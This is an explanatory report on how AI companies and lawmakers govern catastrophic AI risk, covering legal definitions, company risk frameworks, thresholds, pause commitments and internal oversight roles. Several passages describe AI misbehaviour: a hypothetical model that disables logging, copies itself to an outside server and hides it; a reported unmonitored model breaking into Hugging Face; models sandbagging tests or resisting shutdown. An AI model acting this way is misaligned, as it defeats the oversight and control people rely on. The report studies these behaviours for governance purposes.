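# How companies govern catastrophic and systemic risk from advanced AI

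## What catastrophic and systemic AI risk means for a company

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that an AI model helps cause mass death, mass injury or very large economic damage, through one event or a linked series of events. Perhaps a dozen companies train models that could plausibly do this, and many thousands more build products on them. To govern the risk, a company decides which harms to watch for, how much risk to accept, who can stop a release and what to do after an accident. Until 2025, companies chose whether and how to do nearly all of this. California, New York and the European Union have since written parts of it into law.

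A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to measure, so laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's threshold is more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the EU's is 10^25. This measure is convenient because a company can calculate it before training begins, but it is a rough proxy for capability. OpenAI observed in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning can now unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

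A developer is a company that trains a frontier model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer uses a model that someone else trained or builds products on it, as a bank does when it runs its customer service on OpenAI's models. One company can be both.

### The harms that companies track

Four kinds of harm recur in company policies. The EU's voluntary code for developers, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires every signatory to assess the same four.

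The worry with biological and chemical weapons is that a model could give expert help to people who lack expertise. For example, someone with undergraduate laboratory training might try to grow a known pathogen and keep failing at steps that textbooks leave out, until a model troubleshoots the mistakes. OpenAI prioritises biological testing over chemical testing because the potential harm is greater, and it thinks a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions. Most lists also include nuclear and radiological weapons, although OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy written with regulators in mind, that fissile material and specialised equipment remain hard to get.

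A cyberattack becomes catastrophic mainly through scale. Suppose a model finds an unknown flaw in control software used by dozens of electricity companies, writes code to exploit it and attacks all of them in one night. Before such models, a skilled human team might have managed to attack only one or two.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. One cause is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. For example, a model left to manage a developer's research computers overnight might, to finish a task, switch off the logging that slows it down, copy itself to an outside server and hide both steps from the engineers. OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement as part of this concern, since models that speed up AI research could advance faster than the company's checks on them.

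Large-scale manipulation is the least settled of the four. A political group could have a model hold private conversations with two million voters before a referendum, adapting each one to the voter's fears without revealing who is behind it. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing before it. Monitoring does seem more likely to find the evidence, but it can only detect a campaign that has already begun.

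### Three definitions and where they part

A company must decide how large these harms must be before special rules apply. The most precise definition is in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), whose text AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). OpenAI uses the term "severe harm" in its Preparedness Framework. The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice specifies what that includes.

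| | SB 53: catastrophic risk | OpenAI: severe harm | EU: systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Death or grave injury of thousands | No number |
| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No number, but a significant impact on the EU market |
| How many events | A single incident | No rule | No rule; chain reactions strengthen the case |
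| What the model does | Gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades control | No fixed list in the definition | Causes harm specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| Manipulation | Not on the list | Not a tracked category | One of four named risks |

If "thousands" starts at two thousand, OpenAI's threshold is at least forty times higher than California's in lives and about two hundred times higher in money. OpenAI argues that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and adds that its other safety work deals with smaller harms. California's lower threshold covers more of the events that might come before a disaster, but it spreads attention thinner. The exact number of people in California's threshold looks more like a product of bargaining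 than of calculation, since an earlier draft of SB 53 set it at 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The EU's drafters defined the risk by its characteristics rather than by numbers. It must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Samwald and colleagues add features that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, including speed, irreversibility and the ability of a small number of people to cause a large effect. This approach misses fewer risks than a threshold based on deaths, but it leaves more room for argument about any risk outside the four that the Code names.

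A hypothetical case shows how much the definitions differ. Eight criminals use a frontier model to attack a company that supplies record-keeping software to several hundred hospitals in California and Germany. The model finds a flaw in the software and writes the attack code, and the criminals review and approve each step. The hospitals lose their records for two weeks, 60 patients die, and the attack causes $3 billion in damage to data and equipment.

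The case exceeds both of California's numerical thresholds but probably still falls outside SB 53, because the statute counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here people were overseeing it. If the criminals had left the model to run unsupervised, the same deaths would count. The damage is too small on either measure to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The EU Code clearly covers the scenario, because its definition of cyber offence includes making large attacks easier for malicious people. All of these definitions concern risks rather than events, so a developer has to judge whether a scenario meets them before any attack happens.

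If a model's bad medical answers killed 60 people one at a time over a year, SB 53's definition would not cover the deaths, because there would be no single incident and none of the three behaviours it lists. The EU definition might cover them as a risk to public health.

OpenAI now uses two definitions. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets legal requirements. That framework uses the California figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, while the Preparedness Framework keeps a higher threshold for the risks the company considers most serious. Using both is defensible because the law sets a minimum and the company still has to rank the risks above it, but staff could apply the wrong threshold to a borderline case.

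The word "systemic" also has several meanings. In finance, it refers to the risk that one failure spreads through a whole system because institutions depend on one another, as when the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 froze lending between banks that had little to do with Lehman. Even a mediocre model could create this kind of risk if forty banks relied on it for credit decisions and it made the same error at all of them. The EU's sense concerns how capable a model is and how far its effects reach, so a model that can help to build a bioweapon carries systemic risk even if no bank has ever used it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses "systemic" to cover both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

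### Why ordinary product safety is not enough

A kettle manufacturer learns from accidents by counting failures, estimating how often they happen, changing the design and, if necessary, recalling the product. This method works well enough for much of what goes wrong with AI, including wrong answers, biased decisions and outages, and a deployer will spend most of its time on such problems.

Companies have very little accident history to learn from when they assess catastrophic AI risk. OpenAI acknowledges that a new kind of risk may require significant safeguards (technical and organisational measures that lower the chance or size of harm) even if the harm has never happened. Developers therefore rely on scenarios, tests of what a model can do, forecasts and expert opinion. Samwald and colleagues tell them to use near misses too, and invoke the precautionary principle where the data do not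 allow a complete assessment. These methods are reasonable, but two competent teams can still examine the same model and disagree about whether it is safe, with no failure rates or accident figures to show which team is right.

The developer also cannot count on customers to raise the alarm. The buyer of a faulty kettle complains, sues or switches brands, but most victims of an epidemic or power cut caused by a customer would have had no dealings with the developer, and that customer would have got what he wanted. Sales may look healthy right up to the event, and refunds and terms of service do nothing for people outside the contract.

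Harm can also begin before a model is released. A thief can steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while the developer is still testing it. A model can also evade control during internal deployment, when the developer uses it in its own work. This is why the California definition covers development, storage and use as well as deployment, and why OpenAI requires safeguards during development at its highest capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards), regardless of its release plans. Nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

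### From voluntary policies to law

Developers wrote the first policies for these risks themselves. In 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed that developers commit in advance to stronger safeguards as their models grew more capable. Anthropic published such a policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework.

Governments then turned the practice into a shared commitment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a risk framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A risk framework is a written policy on which severe risks a company tracks, how it measures them and what it does at each level of risk. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could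 not keep its risks below the limits in their frameworks. They largely set those limits themselves, and no one could punish a signatory that broke its commitments.

California's legislators acted on that weakness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their first bill, the stricter SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 followed a year later. In its findings, the legislature credits the major developers with making frameworks an industry practice but says that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. Wharton, in *SB 53*, describes the act as the first statute in the United States to focus squarely on AI safety.

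In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the threshold as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor negotiated amendments, and the final version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the ban with disclosure duties. It copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, but adds that a fall in share value does not count as damage to property.

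Both state laws thus leave most of the substance to the companies. A large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it, but neither law sets a maximum level of risk, so a company that commits to little can comply easily. The EU's written requirements go further. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and those that sign the Code must also justify their criteria for judging a risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

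### Who has to comply, and from when

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Only "large" developers, whose gross revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must have a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions.

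The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed its amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The computing threshold is the same as California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the revenue test is too. The act covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, which in practice should mean nearly every commercial one. Accredited universities in the state are exempt for academic research.

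In the EU the threshold is ten times lower. *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and it also lets the European Commission designate models itself. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code said they expected this to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. Signing is optional and does not prove compliance with the act. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, EUbusiness reports.

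None of these laws requires a deployer that only uses someone else's frontier model to write a framework. The EU has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and some of these rules apply to deployers. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The postponement does not change the duties on developers of the most capable models.

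## Writing the risk framework and its thresholds

A developer writing a risk framework chooses which risks to cover, describes how each could cause harm, sets the level of model capability at which it will act, states how much risk it accepts, assigns safeguards, and says what it will do if those safeguards are not ready. A company that keeps that last commitment could lose months of sales while its competitors carry on. Anthropic's largest change to its framework in 2026 was to this commitment.

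Anthropic revises its framework more often than most companies do. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is the ninth since September 2023. It seems to have still been current in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing on the company's policy page dated later than its August risk report, a periodic assessment of the total risk from its models.

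On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November, although *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must now pass at each stage between training and release.

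Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, xAI published its *Risk Management Framework* in August, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September. Any of the three may have changed since.

### Choosing the risks

OpenAI gives a risk its closest attention only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and the company must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible.

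OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not fit these criteria. It moved nuclear weapons to a second list, "research categories", partly because studying them fully requires classified information. That list also includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, because OpenAI considers its own account of the danger too immature.

Under the measurability criterion, a danger that nobody can measure yet gets lighter treatment than an equally severe one that can be measured. OpenAI partly makes up for this by specifying responses for some research categories. For example, if a model might deliberately underperform in tests, the company will either find a way to draw out its full ability or assume a cautious upper estimate.

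Anthropic lists four thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The other two cover sabotage by misaligned models in positions of trust and the automation of research. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all do. It says it keeps this policy for the risks it prioritises most and deals with wider legal duties in separate documents.

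After choosing a risk, the company writes a threat model, which is an account of the steps from a person's intention to the harm. OpenAI splits a biological attack into five stages: forming the idea, acquiring materials, growing the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. An AI model that helps only with the idea adds little risk, because ideas are easy to find, while help with the laboratory work can make an attempt succeed that would otherwise have failed. Testers use the threat model to decide which abilities to look for, and engineers use it to decide where a safeguard would do most good. It doesn't help against an attacker who takes a route it leaves out.

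### Setting the thresholds

OpenAI has two thresholds for each risk, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the danger from an existing kind of attack or accident, and Critical if it creates a kind with no precedent.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a person with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
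| Cyberattacks | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
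| What OpenAI requires | Security controls during development, and adequate safeguards before release | Adequate safeguards during development, and a halt until the company has specified them |

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, its most dangerous level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's Astra model at that level for cyberattacks and described the safeguards the model would need. OpenAI had not yet published the updated framework, so it seems to have shaped its rules for Critical around the first model to reach it.

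Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a threshold that people can apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

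Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two normal years of progress in one. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold, so double the rate would mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, in a year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that, because progress may not increase in proportion to effort.

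Anthropic changed this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July change excluded the case where AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace the same. Anthropic's reason was that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating.

Anthropic and the evaluator METR soon disagreed over this threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than two. METR got 1.97 using the company's private figures, according to Zinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. On 10 November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for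 future models and its overall rate of progress.

Nothing dangerous happens between 1.97 and 2.00, and any numerical threshold draws a similarly arbitrary line. The advantage of a number is that outsiders can check the calculation and object, though here they could do so only partly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

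Precise rules are also easier to violate. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It responded by testing every six months instead of every three and by making its rules on method more general. This was probably sensible, since rushing makes tests worse, but it also shows that a company can extend its own deadlines after missing them.

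xAI went furthest towards simple numbers. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biological and chemical weapons, and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with access to the model can check these figures, but they measure behaviour in a test and say little about the chance of a disaster. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

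### Attaching safeguards

OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and misaligned models. It can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse, monitoring for misuse, or limiting access to people it trusts. To address misalignment, it can show that the model is unable to cause the harm alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other models would detect any attempt to cause the harm, or that the model has no access to the tools it would need. Staff then write a report on how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.

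Anthropic used to list the controls that each future level of ability would require. It found such lists too rigid and now asks for a strong argument that the danger is contained. This amounts to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI is moving in the same direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. It said it was still writing the framework for these documents.

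A company can adapt an argument to a threat that nobody foresaw when it wrote its policy. But a requirement to make a "strong argument" is also harder to fail than a checklist, because someone has to judge the argument's strength, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. An auditor can more easily check a specific rule, such as one requiring two people to approve every copy of the model's weights.

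The five companies' texts differ most in what happens when safeguards fall short.

| Company and date of text | Risks | What triggers action | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Descriptions of ability, applied by judgement | A promised delay in two competitive situations, otherwise a decision case by case |
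| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High and Critical levels | No release at High, no further development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | A "critical capability level" for each risk | No general release until managers accept the safety case |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | How much the model helps with a listed attack scenario | No release at High, no further development at Critical |
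| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Scores on named tests | No release until the scores are within limits |

On paper, OpenAI and Meta make the firmest promises, since both commit to stopping development at their highest risk level. Meta's promise covers less than it seems to, because a model reaches Critical, Meta's highest level, only if it would uniquely enable an attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release. A model could therefore stay below Critical because a similar one exists elsewhere.

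### How much risk to accept

A risk tolerance is the probability and size of harm that a company states it will accept. Without one, nobody can tell whether a safeguard is good enough.

Suppose twenty groups a year attempt a biological attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. That makes 0.02 expected successes a year, or one every 50 years. If a new model raises each group's chance to 0.3%, expected successes rise to 0.06 a year. The model therefore adds 0.04 a year, or one successful attack every 25 years.

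The developer builds safeguards that remove 99% of the added risk, which leaves 0.0004 attacks a year. That is four times its stated tolerance of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. To meet the limit, the safeguards would have to remove 99.75% of the added risk. Without a stated tolerance, a manager who heard "99% effective" would probably have approved the release.

None of the five companies publishes a calculation like this for its models. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic asks whether attackers would become "significantly more likely" to succeed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses phrases such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" in its headings.

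The main reason is probably that nobody knows the inputs, given how little accident history there is. The safeguards in the example would meet the tolerance exactly if five groups a year attempted an attack, but the remaining risk would be twenty times the tolerance if a hundred did. When Anthropic loosened its testing rules in 2024, it said the science was too immature even to predict precisely how far a model was from a threshold.

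Companies also have less admirable reasons not to publish a risk tolerance. Courts and victims' families would be able to see how many deaths the company had decided to accept, and outsiders could show that a release had broken the company's own limit. Still, rough figures are useful even if they are wrong by a factor of ten. Two managers may both call a risk "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000, and they will not discover the difference until they write the numbers down.

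Competitors' models complicate this calculation. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to existing risk, which includes the risk from competitors' models. Suppose a rival has already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, so every group's chance of success is already 0.3%. A second unprotected model then adds almost no risk. Its developer could release it and stay within tolerance, and so could the next company, while the world remained at 0.06 expected attacks a year.

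OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection, and finds that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than that competitor. Anthropic requires a published comparison with competitors and an account of the benefits of going ahead, along with approval from above the chief executive if competitors' conduct is a major part of its argument for doing so. It also commits to disclosing when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk that already exists. These rules make such arguments visible but do not stop several companies from making them at once.

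### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards in place, regardless of what anyone else did. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait, even if a competitor released a similar model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, and the two sets of measures differ widely in places. For models that could help a well-funded team make new biological weapons, it recommends security roughly at level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which should stop most attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least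 as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. For automated research, it recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. Its own plan includes detailed logs of AI development and ambitious research projects on security.

Anthropic made three new commitments that depend on competitors:

- If it has a model that crosses the automated research threshold, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
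- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay covers the case that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments do not cover. It also admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. The filing of 10 November adds another uncertainty, because the promises concern particular models and the filing does not name one that crosses the threshold.

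Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. Total risk depends on all developers, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company also loses its ability to study the most advanced models and influence policy. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind had reasoned similarly in 2025, when it presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry because they would protect society only if other developers adopted them too.

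Critics object that the old promise mattered because it was unconditional. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of actions that made him question what Anthropic stands for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reproduces the list. Calvin also complained that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial.

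*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) makes a deeper objection to Anthropic's aim of improving the industry by example. It argues that a company that stays at the frontier to set an example also encourages others to race there, and that Anthropic's example is far from adequate. Amodei replies that rivals do copy good practices, for instance when they learn that job candidates chose Anthropic because of such a practice.

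The collective action argument is partly right, because a pause by one company out of six might reduce total risk very little. But each of the six can make the same argument by pointing to the other five. It also depends on the judgement that continuing development does more for safety than stopping would, and the company making that judgement stands to earn billions by continuing.

A promise made in advance also helps get the work done on time. If a late safeguard will stop a release, managers will find the engineers the staff to finish it. Anthropic hopes to keep some of this pressure through its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. One goal was to become better at finding ways round its own biological weapons safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records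 that it achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is decent evidence that public goals can work when meeting them does not delay a product.

Anthropic has also paused without being required to. On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Without the old promise, Anthropic may still pause, but customers and competitors cannot predict from the policy when it will, or hold the company to a pause if it decides against one.

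### Pausing together

The main argument for industry-wide pauses is that if every developer stops at the same threshold, none loses ground to the others and total risk falls. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both made versions of this argument in the autumn of 2026.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He favoured checkpoints over an open-ended pause, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A model that reached a certain ability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it went further. He also wanted governments to grant limited exemptions from competition law, because rivals that agree to delay their products could otherwise look like a cartel.

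In his second essay, in November, he turned to legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists five proposals, including a regulator with the power to block unsafe models and a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could build its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic adopted its own version of this wait, and after training a model it now waits 14 days before using it for research on the next model's capabilities. It also delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

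OpenAI called on 30 November for shared thresholds that a developer could pass only by demonstrating adequate safeguards, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна reported in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* that OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to a model's IQ. OpenAI accepts that such a measure does not show whether people can control the model. Its first suggested test is whether a developer can monitor the model's behaviour well enough.

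A shared pause faces problems that a company acting alone does not. Someone has to decide when a model has reached the threshold, and the dispute over 1.97 shows how much could depend on a small difference in method. Companies or governments could also break the agreement in secret, which Amodei acknowledges is a particular danger with authoritarian states. And until the rules exist, a company can support them without changing what it does, which raises the suspicion that its support is insincere. The delays that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted on their own weaken that suspicion, though a law would still be much harder to abandon than a delay.

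### What outside scores can show

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The criteria were drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries and cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could have scored 52% by adopting, for each criterion, the best practice already in use among the twelve.

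Nearly all the companies were weakest in the same areas. They generally did not state a numerical risk tolerance, specify the abilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for risks they had not already thought of. Anthropic's February rewrite came after this study and would presumably lower the company's score on pausing.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on their frameworks and on other areas, such as current harms, governance and openness. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The index relies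 heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell the institute, so a secretive company may score badly even if its work is safe.

A company's framework can score well for rules that the company doesn't follow. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model at the High level for cyberattacks internally on a large scale. Yet Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. A reader scoring the framework in June 2026 could have given full marks for that safeguard, with no way to know it was switched off.

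Scores can also mislead in the other direction, because a company that promises little can keep every promise, while one that sets demanding rules will sometimes break them, as Anthropic did with its three-day delay in 2024. Comparing frameworks helps customers and regulators see what a company has left out. To check whether the company follows its framework, they would need test records, logs and the minutes of the meetings where managers decided to go ahead.

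## Dividing responsibility inside management

Every rule in a risk framework needs somebody to carry it out, and somebody else to notice if they don't. Banks divide this work using the three lines model. The first line is the people who take the risk, such as a lending team that earns more when it lends more. The second is a risk function that sets limits and challenges the lenders. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs, and reports to the board.

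Suppose a team training a frontier model wants to switch off some monitoring because it slows the work. The training team owns the risk, so it has to show that the change is safe. A risk officer asks what the monitoring has caught and can object to the plan. Three months later, internal auditors check the logs of twenty training runs and find that monitoring was off in three runs where the records said it was on. The company needs all three groups because the training team wants its run to finish, the risk officer may have approved the plan, and the auditors arrive too late to prevent the problems they find.

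Dividing responsibility this way can also give false comfort. Lenders may take less care when they know someone else will check their work, and risk staff often depend on the lenders for information. That dependence is probably worse at an AI developer, because the people who built a new model usually understand it best.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can object

OpenAI, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have each assigned the role of challenger differently. OpenAI gives it to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company, and Anthropic gives it to a single Responsible Scaling Officer. G42's February 2025 framework created a Frontier AI Governance Board, which is a management committee despite its name. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel.

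| Company and date of text | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The group, but it cannot block a decision |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Staff experts, who draft the risk report, and colleagues who criticise it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | The officer, by withholding approval |
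| G42, February 2025 | The Governance Board, which reviews risk assessments | Unclear | The Governance Board, by taking serious breaches to senior executives |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and, if the model has crossed a threshold, another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest alternatives. OpenAI states that its leaders may also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Those leaders choose the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who objects too often may not be reappointed.

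This design is defensible because one identifiable person answers for each decision, and a committee cannot block a release by never finishing its review. OpenAI also records the group's reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary, so there is evidence if the chief executive overrules a warning. But the chief executive is also responsible for revenue, and the group may learn to recommend only what he is likely to accept.

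Anthropic's officer has more formal power. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision jointly, which seems to mean that neither can go ahead alone, although the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The officer also reviews major contracts and checks that safety work has enough resources. The role's weak point is independence. In 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer, whereas a bank would not normally let its head of lending run the risk function too.

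Most developers have published even less about these roles. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, another version of their scoring of twelve companies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role in little detail. The median was zero. For most of the twelve, it was also unclear who had the final say or a veto. These scores, too, cover only what companies have published.

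Governance was the area where companies could improve most by copying one another. A company that matched the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, while the median score was 20%. Appointing a risk officer requires no new science, so the gap is harder to excuse than the lack of numerical risk tolerances.

### Internal audit

The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to make someone responsible for checking whether their management of systemic risk works, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories choose who does the checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a unit like those in banks and listed companies. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan based on where the risks are greatest, and the board would approve it and receive the findings.

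The auditors could examine three things:

- **The model.** They would check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model really behaves, and whether its filters stop harmful answers.
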